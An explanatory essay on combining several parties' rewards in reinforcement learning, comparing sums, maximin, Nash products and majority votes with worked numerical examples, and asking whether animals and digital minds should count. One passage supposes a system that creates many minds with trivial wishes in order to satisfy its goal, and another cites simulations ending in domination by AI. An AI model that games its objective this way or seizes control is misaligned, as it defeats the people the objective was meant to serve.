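# Maximin and Pareto-optimal reinforcement learning for several parties, and setting the weights by majority vote

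## The problem and the concepts it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The standard theory assumes one stream of rewards and so one measure of success. A system that acts for several parties, whether persons, groups or machines, has a separate stream for each, and behaviour that brings one party more reward may bring another less. Because the system can follow only one rule of behaviour, its designers have to combine the parties' measures of success into a single objective.

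They could try to make the worst-off party as well off as possible. Or they could give every party a weight and maximise the weighted total. Somebody then has to set the weights, and a vote is an obvious way to do it.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary delivery company that trains a system to maximise completed deliveries. The total rises, but service to some places gets much worse, because dense neighbourhoods are an easier source of reward. When the engineers raise the reward for the neglected places, service to other places gets worse. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) gives a public-health example in which staff with a limited budget must decide which members of a health programme to contact, and a reward that favours older people competes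 with one that favours people on low incomes.

The same question arises, less visibly, in training language models. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and the developer pools the comparisons into one training signal. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that pooling mostly avoids the question of how to reconcile people who disagree, and they cite earlier findings that it can give minority groups too little weight.

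### Policies, rewards and returns

The usual model of the task is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. A policy's return is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on.

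Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, works through the arithmetic for a traffic signal. Ten cars wait on the north-south road and four on the east-west road. The reward at each step is minus the number of waiting cars, γ is 0.9, a green light clears its road, and one new car then arrives on each road. A policy that always gives green to the longer queue reduces the total from 14 cars to 6 and then to a steady 3, so its return is −14 − 5.4 − 24.3 = −43.7. Giving green to the shorter queue first, and following the same policy afterwards, yields −49.1. With a single measure of success, the first option is better because its return is higher.

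A multi-objective Markov decision process changes one thing: each action now yields a list of rewards instead of a single reward. The list may stand for different criteria, such as cost and time, but Fan and colleagues read it as the fortunes of different users, one entry per user, and that reading suits a system with several parties. In the notation of *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), the process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p, a reward function **r**, a distribution μ over starting states, and the discount factor γ. With n parties, **r**(s, a) is a list of n numbers, and party i's return under policy π is

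vᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. Every policy thus corresponds to a list of returns (v₁, …, vₙ), and choosing a policy means choosing among such lists. The return serves as the measure of the party's utility.

Using a single γ assumes that all parties are equally patient. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. An expansion would cost each of them $1 million once and bring each $6 million a year afterwards. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. By the paper's formula, expanding at once is worth 11 to Alice and 2 to Bob (in millions), and never expanding is worth 9 and 4.5. Waiting two years and then expanding is worth about 9.9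 and 4.2, the highest total for any waiting time, although neither owner would choose it alone. So parties can disagree even when they receive the same rewards. Maximising the total also requires a policy that keeps count of the years, whereas with a shared discount factor the policy can depend on the current state alone.

Using expected returns as utilities is itself a choice, since one could instead score each run separately and average the scores. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability against one that reliably gives both slightly less than 0.5. On expected returns, the first policy looks fair and slightly better, with 0.5 for each user. But one user gets nothing in every actual run, so they prefer to score each run separately. The two procedures agree for a weighted sum but can differ for the other objectives below, which matters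 to a designer whose system will run only once. Scoring the expected returns is simpler, and it is the procedure that fits the definition of utility just given.

### Pareto-optimality

One policy dominates another if it gives every party at least as much and gives some party more, so nobody has a reason to want the dominated policy. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy dominates it, which means that any change that helps one party leaves another worse off. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) calls this a common demand on an agent that decides for several parties, which the paper calls principals. It also cites John Harsanyi's theorem that, if the parties share the same beliefs about what each policy will lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

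*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) uses a slightly laxer definition of Pareto optimality for two parties, under which a policy fails only if another policy is strictly better for both. Under this definition, the availability of (5, 4) doesn't rule out (5, 3), whereas it does under the stricter definition.

It also matters whether the system may randomise. Röpke scores four settings of the traffic signal on two objectives, minus the delay and the safety of the junction:

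- setting 1: (−10, 9)
- setting 2: (−8, 7)
- setting 3: (−12, 7)
- setting 4: (−9, 7.5)

Setting 2 dominates setting 3 because it is equally safe and quicker. No single setting dominates setting 4, so setting 4 is Pareto-optimal among fixed settings. But a coin toss between settings 1 and 2 gives (−9, 8) on average, which is the same delay as setting 4 with more safety, so setting 4 is dominated once mixtures are allowed. In a mixture of the kind used in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the system selects one policy at random at the start and keeps to it.

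Pareto-optimality does little more than rule out waste, meaning outcomes where one party could gain without another losing. There are usually many Pareto-optimal states, and *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) separates the question of how to reach one from the question of which to prefer. Kim and colleagues argue that in practice the full set is often too large to compute, and that a decision-maker who had it would still have no guidance on how to choose.

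### From many utilities to one number

A welfare function is a formula that turns the parties' utilities u₁, …, uₙ into one number, which the system then maximises.

The weighted sum is w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. It is the easiest objective to use in reinforcement learning because, if the parties share a discount factor, the designer can add up the weighted rewards at each step and apply ordinary single-reward methods. But a large gain for one party can outweigh the neglect of another. Fan and colleagues point out that, with equal weights, utilities of (10, 0) score higher than utilities of (4, 4).

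Maximin maximises the lowest utility among the parties, min(u₁, …, uₙ). Gains to anyone other than the worst-off party don't change this minimum, so maximin ranks (4, 4, 4) and (4, 9, 9) equally, although the second dominates the first. The usual fix is leximin, which breaks ties by the second-lowest utility, then the third-lowest, and so on.

The Nash product multiplies the parties' utilities together, each measured from a zero point that has to be chosen. The product is zero when any party is at its zero point, and for a given total it is largest when the utilities are equal, so it favours balance but still gives weight to gains for the better-off. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models in small two-player games, sets each player's zero point at the lowest payoff that player could receive in the game.

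All three objectives (the sum with equal weights) belong to one family, the power means:

Wₚ(u) = ( (u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks policies exactly as the equal-weight sum does. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its value approaches the n-th root of the Nash product as p approaches 0, and the lowest utility as p goes to minus infinity. The formula requires positive utilities, so Kim and colleagues assume positive rewards. They report that power means are the only welfare functions that meet a set of standard conditions, including that a gain to any party never counts against a policy, that relabeling the parties makes no difference, and that multiplying everybody's utility by the same number doesn't change the ranking. *Optimal Voting* (2026) extends the family in the other direction to maximax, where only the best-off party counts. Maximax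 largely represents unfairness, and the paper includes it mainly because it belongs to the family.

Majority rule compares two options and picks the one that more voters prefer, so it needs only their preferences, not their utilities. The result depends on how many voters are on each side, not on how much any of them stands to gain or lose. With three or more options there may be no winner, since one majority can prefer x to y, another y to z, and another z to x. The voters need not be the same people as the parties, since a group's interests may be counted even if it has no vote, as with children in most elections.

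### Three parties, three policies, three answers

A small example shows how far the objectives can diverge. A system acts for two human groups, A and B, and a machine, M. The system can follow policy P, Q or R. The example assumes that M's interests count and that the parties' utilities, given below, are on the same scale.

| Policy | A | B | M | Equal-weight sum | Nash product | Lowest utility |
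|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 | 1 | **17** | 60 | 1 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 | **108** | 3 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** |

(The sum column gives plain totals. Weights of one third each would divide every total by three and leave the order unchanged.)

The equal-weight sum selects P, the Nash product selects Q and maximin selects R. All three policies are Pareto-optimal, so that criterion cannot decide between them. P gives A more than any alternative does, and R gives M more than any alternative does, so nothing dominates P or R. To dominate Q, a policy or mixture would have to give B at least 6 and M at least 3. Putting any probability on R gives B less than 6, and every mixture of P and Q that includes P gives M less than 3.

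Nor does randomising change the three answers:

- The total under any mixture is an average of 17, 15 and 12, so it cannot exceed 17.
- M's utility under any mixture is an average of 1, 3 and 4. It cannot exceed 4, and neither can the lowest utility.
- For the Nash product, divide each party's utility by what Q gives that party and add the three ratios. Q scores 3, P scores 10/6 + 6/6 + 1/3 = 3, and R scores 4/6 + 4/6 + 4/3, or about 2.67. No mixture can score above 3, so the average ratio is at most 1. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average of the same numbers, so the product of the ratios is also at most 1, and the Nash product is at most 108.

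Fan and colleagues prefer to score each draw separately. This leads to the same conclusion if the table's figures are what each party actually receives, because a mixture's score is then an average of the three policies' scores and cannot exceed the best of them.

The power means cover the range between these answers. Among the three unmixed policies, P ranks first when p is above about 0.52, Q when p is between about −3.1 and 0.52, and R when p is lower. A designer who lowers p from 0.6 to 0.4 therefore switches from P to Q, which takes four units from A and gives two to M, although nothing in the example makes 0.52 morally important. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p can produce very different policies.

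Changing the zero point of the Nash product does not change which option it favours here. If utilities are measured from each party's lowest value in the table, as in *GT-HarmBench*, the products are 0 for P, 8 for Q and 0 for R. In that benchmark's games, the welfare functions mostly favour the same outcome. The main exception is Chicken, where the sum is often the same for mutual cooperation as for an outcome in which only one player gives way, while the Nash product and the minimum favour mutual cooperation alone.

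Majority rule gives yet another result. If A, B and M have one vote each, the maximin policy R loses to both P and Q by two votes to one, even though it is the only policy under which everyone gets at least 4. P and Q tie, because A prefers P, M prefers Q, and B gets 6 under both.

### The order of the decisions

A real designer would have to make several decisions that are already made in the table. The first is which parties count. Without M, policy P dominates both Q and R, and the conflict disappears. The second is how to compare the parties' utilities. Saying that P has the highest total assumes that one unit of utility for A is worth the same as one unit for M, which the rewards don't guarantee. Only after these decisions does it make sense to choose an objective. The designer then needs a training method that can reach that objective, because a real system has to learn its policy from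 experience rather than pick one from a table.

In Rosenfeld and Xu's account, a social planner sets the weights, and equal weights are as much a value judgement as any others. With weights of 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for M, the weighted sum selects R instead of P. Maximin doesn't require anyone to set weights in advance, though its calculation produces implied weights. A designer who uses a weighted sum must either choose the weights or let voters choose them, which requires deciding who may vote and by what rule.

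## Deciding which humans and machines count

In the three-party example, whoever decides whether M counts also decides whether there is any conflict to resolve.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examines proposals to have AI systems follow the ethical views of society. The designers of such a system must decide whose values to include (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum argues that society has no single view for a system to discover, because different decisions produce different views.

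Designers also cannot leave these decisions to the system. A process can reconsider its own membership, but only by a procedure that someone has already chosen. Baum notes that women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Choosing a default setting is also a decision about who has standing. A self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives standing to them but not to everyone else affected by the pollution. Baum cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13% with the car's programming, which would be a large amount of energy across a worldwide fleet.

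### Parties and voters

Baum uses "standing" to mean having one's ethical views included. A system with weights must also distinguish the parties whose utilities enter the objective from the voters who help set the weights. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* borrows Baum's scheme but widens standing to cover "morally relevant interests" as well as views. A being must have interests to count as a party and views to vote.

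Children have interests but no vote, and according to Baum about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Elections exclude them because they cannot yet make reasoned judgements about candidates, but that does not justify giving their utility a weight of zero. Future generations can't vote either, and Baum expects an AI system to give them little consideration unless its designers give them standing from the start. He discusses proxies, people who speak for those who cannot. A proxy could vote on the weights without being a party, and so could an AI system that its designers consulted only for its judgement.

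A machine's claim to be a party depends on whether things can go well or badly for it, while its claim to a vote depends more on its capacity to judge, or on a principle that everyone affected should have a say. Baum reports the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard's proposal that an AI system should have legal standing if it has complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits. Baum thinks the bar for moral standing should if anything be lower, since a being can have interests without being able to function in a court.

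### Only humans as parties

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, develop an objective in which only humans count. Their model has one robot and several humans. The robot computes its reward from the humans' power, defined as their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, and receives no reward from the world.

The calculation has three steps:

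1. For each person and each possible goal, the robot estimates the probability that the person could reach the goal, given what that person knows and how others are likely to behave.
2. It raises each probability to a power greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than gambles, and adds up the results. The base-2 logarithm of that sum is the person's power W, in bits. Someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has 1 bit, and someone who can choose among four has 2.
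3. It adds up −2^(−W) over all the people. (A further transformation discourages trading power now for power later.)

If two people each have 1 bit of power, the total is −½ − ½ = −1. If the robot removes one person's last choice, that person's term falls to −1, and the total stays below −1 however much power the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly for this property. At any one moment, the formula ranks outcomes in the same order as the power mean with p = −1 of each person's effective number of options, 2^W. It therefore lies between the ordinary average and maximin.

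Every goal enters the formula as a probability between 0 and 1, so nobody gains influence by wanting things more intensely. Counting only humans is a design choice made for safety and human wellbeing, and it doesn't require assuming that machines lack moral standing. Heitzig and Potham also want the robot to have an incentive to protect itself from harm, presumably because a broken robot can't help anybody.

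A common defence of counting only humans is that people care about other beings, so those beings will count indirectly. Moret attributes versions of this view to the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell. The three-party example shows the limits of this defence. Suppose A and B each value a unit of utility for M half as much as a unit of their own. The two humans' utilities then total 17 under P, 15 under Q and 12 under R, the same totals as if M were a party. But the lower of the two humans' utilities, including their concern for M, is 6.5 under P, 7.5 under Q and 6 under R, so maximin over the humans selects Q and gives M 3. If M were a party, maximin would give it 4. M would also have no protection if the humans stopped caring about it.

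### Counting other minds

Moret objects to the human-only version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent system should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had longer to think. The objection is easier to see if the designers extrapolate only the wishes of men, or only those of the laboratory's chief executive. Well-informed men might give women's interests equal weight, but few people would risk relying on that when they could include women directly. Moret argues that animals and digital minds (conscious or otherwise morally significant minds that run on computers) face a worse version of this risk, and cites factory farming as evidence of how humans treat beings they exclude from moral concern.

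Moret would include every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because some chance of harm is worse than none. One objection is that most people would probably vote against this, which would make it undemocratic. Moret replies that this assumes only humans have a claim to representation, whereas a familiar democratic principle gives a claim to all whose interests a decision affects. The reply succeeds against the idea that a vote among humans could fairly settle who is included, but it leaves open how to include non-humans against the wishes of most of the people whose cooperation is needed. Moret accepts that a backlash could leave non-humans worse off. A botched attempt could also be worse than a narrower scheme, for instance if the system created vast numbers of digital minds and failed to detect their suffering. Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to implement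 the proposal.

Digital minds might even have stronger claims than humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency a super-beneficiary, and one with superhuman moral status a super-patient. They concentrate on super-beneficiaries because the possibility of super-patients is more controversial. Digital minds might need few resources to copy and maintain, run thousands of times faster than a brain, feel more intense pleasure, or have preferences that are very easy to satisfy. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it could support either one month of human life or a total of 120 months of digital life. An equal-weight sum would favour the digital minds if a month was worth even roughly as much to each of them as to the human. Shulman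 and Bostrom conclude that, in the simplest utilitarian case, humans would have to hand over everything to the digital minds.

Maximin is vulnerable to a different kind of mind, one with enormous needs. Such a being can remain the worst off however much it receives, and a maximin system keeps directing resources to it as long as they do it any good. A being that flourishes on very little soon stops being the worst off, and after that it has no further claim on the system.

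### Proposals that include both humans and machines

Published proposals that apply maximin or Pareto-optimality to humans and machines jointly are hard to find, if any exist. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use similar terms. They offer the equal-weight sum and maximin as possible benchmarks for an AI system that serves society as a whole, and they call AI systems agents. But they define an agent as anything that it is useful to describe as pursuing goals. A chess program could fit that definition without being a member of society whose utility the system should protect.

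*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) contains the closest thing to a joint objective. It proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which humans and AI systems benefit each other within limits that institutions enforce. The model gives every human and AI agent separate numbers for physical viability, psychological trust and social legitimacy, and gives each AI agent another for its freedom to develop. The objective is a weighted sum of safety, mutual utility, reversibility and developmental freedom, minus conflict.

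Those weights attach to features of the whole society, so the objective can be high while one person or machine does badly. It contains no minimum over the parties and no test for whether one outcome Pareto-dominates another. The simulations simplify further by tracking the average viability of humans, which can hide the worst-off person entirely. Their index of coexistence reaches 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much. Of the starting points Chakraborty tried, 52.5% led to coexistence and 40.5% to domination by AI. He describes the simulations as illustrative, and their parameters don't come from any real society, so they show how the equations behave but only weakly support any particular way of counting machines.

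Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that looks more like a maximin solution, though they don't present it as one. It gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They estimate that this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything, judged by total welfare. By ordinary human standards, it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because advanced AI would make total resources so large. Suppose that each side scores its favourite outcome at 1 and getting nothing at 0. If either side takes everything, the lower score is 0. Under the compromise the lower score is about 0.9, so maximin selects it. This result depends on the choice of scale and assumes that the bargain holds. Shulman and Bostrom think that maintaining the bargain is the harder problem, since humans would be greatly outnumbered.

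### Training rewards and welfare

M's utilities of 1, 3 and 4 are stipulated. A designer with a real machine would have to measure them, and the machine's training reward would be the wrong measure because designers choose it to shape behaviour. In the traffic-signal example, the reward was minus the number of waiting cars, which reflects the drivers' interests but does not measure how the controller is faring.

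The level of the reward is also arbitrary. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 10 to the reward at every step adds 100 to every policy's return. The better traffic policy then scores 56.3 instead of −43.7, and the worse one 50.9 instead of −49.1. Their order is the same, so the controller should still choose the better policy. If returns measured welfare, an engineer could change a controller's welfare from bad to good by adding a constant to its reward.

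Reinforcement learning might also produce behavioural evidence of pain. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, which they present as tentative, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) imagine a virtual animal with damage sensors that trigger negative rewards. Training could teach it to protect an injured limb, plan ahead to avoid damage and look for a virtual painkiller, all of which researchers treat as signs of pain in real animals. The behaviour would be the evidence, regardless of the reward values used in training. But they accept that a system might behave this way and still lack some internal feature that matters.

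Baum suggests that people might infer an AI system's values from its source code. Knowing what the system wants would be a start on theories that equate welfare with satisfied preferences, but it would not be enough on theories that require conscious experience. In 2023 Bostrom and Shulman thought it unclear whether existing or near-term systems were conscious to any degree, and reported considerable disagreement about the criteria for consciousness and for moral status. The later proposals above don't provide a measure of machine welfare, since Heitzig and Potham don't need one and Chakraborty assigns states to AI agents by assumption. For now, then, any values entered in M's column are assumptions. Chakraborty also cites research showing that people often see more mind in machines than the machines warrant, which is a reason to distrust a user's impression that a system is happy or suffering.

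### What happens when M is copied

Suppose M does count, and someone makes identical copies of it. Each copy gets the same as M: 1 under P, 3 under Q and 4 under R. With k machines in all, the totals are 16 + k for P, 12 + 3k for Q and 8 + 4k for R.

| Machines | Total, P | Total, Q | Total, R | Sum selects | Votes for R, against P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 15 | 12 | P | 1 to 2 |
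| 2 | 18 | 18 | 16 | P or Q | 2 to 2 |
| 3 | 19 | 21 | 20 | Q | 3 to 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 24 | 24 | Q or R | 4 to 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 27 | 28 | R | 5 to 2 |

With three machines the sum selects Q instead of P, and with five it selects R, although no human's circumstances or preferences have changed. Taking the average instead of the sum makes no difference. The Nash product selects Q with one or two machines, but with three it selects R, because the product is 60 for P, 972 for Q and 1,024 for R.

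As copies of M are added, R wins a majority vote sooner than it wins under the sum. A and B both prefer P and Q to R, and every copy of M prefers R, so three machines outvote the two humans. Under the sum, R needs five machines to win, because the sum includes the humans' larger stakes and a vote does not. If a machine majority could vote on the weights, it might also reduce those of A and B to zero.

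Maximin still selects R, because a duplicate of someone already present cannot change the lowest utility under each policy, which is still 1, 3 or 4. But this holds only if copying leaves everyone's utility unchanged, as it does in the table. Often it won't, and copying affects maximin wherever the parties draw on a common stock. Suppose a system has 12 units to share out and each party's utility equals its share. Maximin gives A, B and M 4 units each. If M becomes three machines, each of the five parties gets 2.4 units, and the humans' combined share falls from 8 units to 4.8. With 98 machines, each human gets 0.12. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same effect in a basic income that pays humans and digital minds equally, because the payment falls below what a human needs to survive as the minds multiply.

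Baum sees no comfortable solution. Machines with standing could far outnumber humans, but denying them a vote merely because they would win resembles apartheid South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. In their 2020 paper, Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change, perhaps by making anyone who creates duplicates share one vote with them. Under that rule, three machines would each have a third of a vote, and R would lose by two votes to one, as it did before the copying.

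Dividing M's weight in the objective in the same way would restore the original totals of 17, 15 and 12, but it is harder to justify. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. If so, five suffering copies are five times as bad as one, and a rule that counts them as a single party ignores four-fifths of the suffering. Because parties are separate from voters, copies could share a vote while each kept its full weight as a party. But the sum would still change as the copies multiplied, so anyone who wanted R could get it by paying for four more machines. Limiting the creation of copies is the more direct remedy.

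Moret considers a version of the problem in which the system itself does the copying. If its goal were to satisfy all the beings who would exist after it acted, it could create many minds with trivial wishes and satisfy those. Moret would therefore have the system act at each moment only for the beings who exist at that moment. This removes the system's incentive to create such minds, but it would not by itself stop a company from adding copies, since they would count as soon as they were running.

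### How one new party can control maximin

Maximin's own weakness is that a newcomer who is worse off than everyone else under every policy determines the choice alone. If a fourth party, Z, is added with a utility of 0.3 under P, 0.2 under Q and 0.1 under R, Z has the lowest utility under all three policies, so maximin compares only Z's utilities and selects P instead of R. This lowers M's utility from 4 to 1 and raises Z's from 0.1 to 0.3. Leximin also selects P, because there is no tie to break. The sum still selects P and the Nash product still selects Q, as they did without Z.

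Z might be a person in desperate need, and many people would then think it right to give Z priority. But Z might also be a very simple program whose utility the designers have put on an unsuitable scale, and maximin would treat it the same way. Someone who wants to steer a maximin system can also create a single mind that is badly off under every policy, but slightly less so under the one its creator prefers. Steering a system that maximizes the sum of utilities takes many minds that are easy to satisfy.

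Moret's rule of including any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience makes such cases more likely. With a sum, the designer can reduce a doubtful party's influence by multiplying its utility by the probability that it is sentient. With maximin, the same correction makes that party more likely to have the lowest utility, and so to determine the policy. If Z has a 1% chance of being sentient, multiplying by 0.01 lowers its utilities to 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, which puts Z even further below the other parties.

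A better method is to calculate the minimum twice, once with Z and once without, and average the two results, weighted by the probability that Z counts. If that probability is 1%, P scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.993, Q scores about 2.97 and R about 3.96, so the system still chooses R. It switches to Q only if the probability exceeds about 91%, and to P at about 95%. The designer still has to supply the probability, and the method does not protect against a party that certainly counts and whose utility is very low only because someone put it on the wrong scale.

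## Putting the parties' utilities on one scale

In the last example, Z's low numbers decided the policy, though we had not established that a low number for Z means the same as a low number for A. Every result in the three-party example so far assumes that the columns share a scale. Without that assumption, each objective can select a different policy.

### What a party's choices reveal

Suppose an observer tries to work out M's utilities from M's choices. M likes R best and P least, so the observer offers M either Q for certain or a gamble that gives R with probability p and P otherwise. If M's utilities for P, Q and R are 1, 3 and 4, the gamble is worth 4p + (1 − p), which equals the 3 that Q gives when p is 2/3. M would also be indifferent at 2/3 if the utilities were 10, 30 and 40, or 6, 8 and 9. The observer can therefore learn from M's choices that Q lies two-thirds of the way from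 P to R, but not the size of M's unit or where M's scale starts. In general, if utilities u explain a party's choices, so do a·u + b for any positive a and any constant b.

Rewards have the same ambiguity. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that someone who watches a party act for long enough may recover a reward function that explains its behaviour, but cannot tell that function from a stretched or shifted version. Doubling one party's rewards leaves that party's own best policy unchanged, yet it can change the best policy for the sum. In the example, doubling M's utilities has the same effect on the sum as adding a second copy of M, which brings Q level with P, but it takes no effort.

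### What each objective needs

*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes comparisons of levels ("M is worse off under P than B is") from comparisons of differences ("A gains more from P instead of R than M loses"). The economist Amartya Sen classified welfare functions by the comparisons they require. The test is to change the numbers in every way the available information allows and see whether the choice stays the same.

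The sum needs a common unit so that differences in utility are comparable between parties. It doesn't need a common starting point, since adding 5 to all of M's utilities adds 5 to every total. Maximin needs comparable levels but not a meaningful unit. If every figure in the table is replaced by its square root, the lowest values become 1, 1.73 and 2, so R is still the maximin choice among the unmixed policies, but the policy with the highest sum changes from P to Q. The Nash product needs a zero point for each party but no common unit, because multiplying M's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10.

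*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) states two uniqueness results for power means, following the economist Hervé Moulin. Only the Nash product ranks outcomes the same way after each party's utilities are multiplied by a separate positive number, and only the equal-weight sum does so after a separate constant is added to each party's utilities. A party's choices determine neither the multiplier nor the constant, so choices alone are not enough to apply any power mean.

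| Change to the original figures | Totals (P, Q, R) | Lowest values | Nash products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **17**, 15, 12 | 1, 3, **4** | 60, **108**, 64 |
| M's multiplied by 10 | 26, 42, **48** | **6**, **6**, 4 | 600, **1,080**, 640 |
| A's divided by 10 | 8, **9.6**, 8.4 | **1**, 0.6, 0.4 | 6, **10.8**, 6.4 |
| 5 added to M's | **22**, 20, 17 | **6**, **6**, 4 | **360**, 288, 144 |

These changes suggest that whether a party gains by exaggerating or understating its utilities depends on the objective. Under the sum, M gets its favourite policy, R, by exaggerating its utilities tenfold. Under maximin, the same exaggeration makes M appear well off, so the system switches from R to P or Q, both of which are worse for M. A gains under maximin by reporting a tenth of its true utilities, because it then appears the worst off and the system selects its favourite, P. Under the sum, that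 understatement would hurt A, because the system would select Q.

The last row shows why the Nash product's zero point matters. Q is ahead when utilities are measured from each party's lowest value, as in *GT-HarmBench*, but lowering M's zero point by 5 puts P ahead. One way to choose the zero point is to use what each party would get without an agreement. Zhong and colleagues describe this bargaining version, in which the ranking stays the same if a party's utilities are rescaled or shifted by a constant, because the constant also raises the party's no-agreement utility and cancels. The designer must then decide what "no agreement" means. For a person, it might be life without the system, but it is hard to define for a machine that exists only to run the system.

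Units also determine what a weight means. Multiplying M's utilities by 10 has the same effect on the ranking as giving M ten times the weight of A or B. Voters can't meaningfully say how much weight M deserves until someone has fixed the unit for M's utilities.

### Scaling every party from 0 to 1

A common remedy sets each party's worst policy at 0 and its best at 1. The formula, which Alamdari and colleagues also give, is

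(utility − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility),

where the lowest and highest run over all the policies available. They drop any party that is indifferent between all policies, since the formula would divide by zero. In the three-party example, with the parties in the order A, B, M, the results are:

- P = (1, 1, 0)
- Q = (1/3, 1, 2/3)
- R = (0, 0, 1)

The scaled values sum to 2 under both P and Q, and to 1 under R. Among unmixed policies, maximin selects Q, where the lowest value is 1/3. If the system may randomise, it can raise the lowest value to 1/2 by choosing P a quarter of the time and Q otherwise. No policy can do better, because A's and M's values always add up to 1. R was the maximin choice on the original figures, but now only M has a reason to favour it. Scaling does remove the incentive for the crude exaggeration in the table, because it cancels the effect of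 multiplying a party's utilities or adding a constant to them.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) defends a version of this remedy as democratic. His proposed system learns a model of every person, asks each modelled person to rate possible futures between 0 and 1, and maximises the average rating. He compares these limits to "one person, one vote", since each person can add only between 0 and 1 to the total. Averaging over many people should also smooth out inconsistencies in how individuals assign values.

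But limiting the ratings to a fixed range is weaker than applying the formula above. If one person rates futures between 0.4 and 0.6 while another uses the whole range, the second has five times as much influence on the choice. Stretching everyone's ratings to fill the range removes this difference, but it treats the gap between best and worst futures as equally important for every party. In the example, B's range is 2 units and A's is 6. If the original units were comparable, scaling would triple B's influence relative to A's without justification.

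The scaled values also depend on which policies are on the list. Suppose we add a policy S that gives A, B and M utilities of 4, 4 and 0. All three existing policies dominate S, but it extends M's range downward. This raises M's scaled value to 1/4 under P and to 3/4 under Q, and P now beats Q by 2.25 to 2.08. If the extra policy gives 0, 4 and 1 instead, it extends A's range, and Q beats P by 2.27 to 2. Whoever draws up the list can therefore decide the outcome by adding an option that everybody rejects. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that no normalisation that leads to Pareto-optimal choices, other than letting one party dictate, is independent of such irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying. In this example, A could break the original tie by falsely claiming that Q is as bad for it as R.

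Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends the 0-to-1 scale without appealing to fairness. The paper starts from the theory that a person's welfare is the extent to which their preferences are satisfied. On this theory, someone at the bottom of their own ranking has no preferences satisfied, so it makes no sense to say that someone else's bottom is lower. The same reasoning applies at the top. Hausman concludes that if the preferences have numerical strengths with an upper and a lower limit, the 0-to-1 rule is the only correct way to compare them.

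Hausman thinks the rule gives implausible answers. It implies that people who can imagine great bliss are worse off than people with modest imaginations, because the same life lies further below the best one they can imagine. He therefore thinks that welfare must be something other than satisfied preferences. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, Weintraub disputes that this is the only available rule. Weintraub also disputes that implausible comparisons are a reason to reject the preference-satisfaction theory, since the same reasoning would count against other plausible accounts of welfare.

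Even if Hausman is right about the rule, his argument gives little support to the scaling in the example, because his scale covers everything a person can conceive, whereas the formula covers the policies the system could follow. In an online discussion of Hausman's article, one reader objected that the rule would make a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as important as a human's. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have morally relevant preferences. Much then depends on deciding who counts, since a very simple program judged to have such preferences would have the same range as a person.

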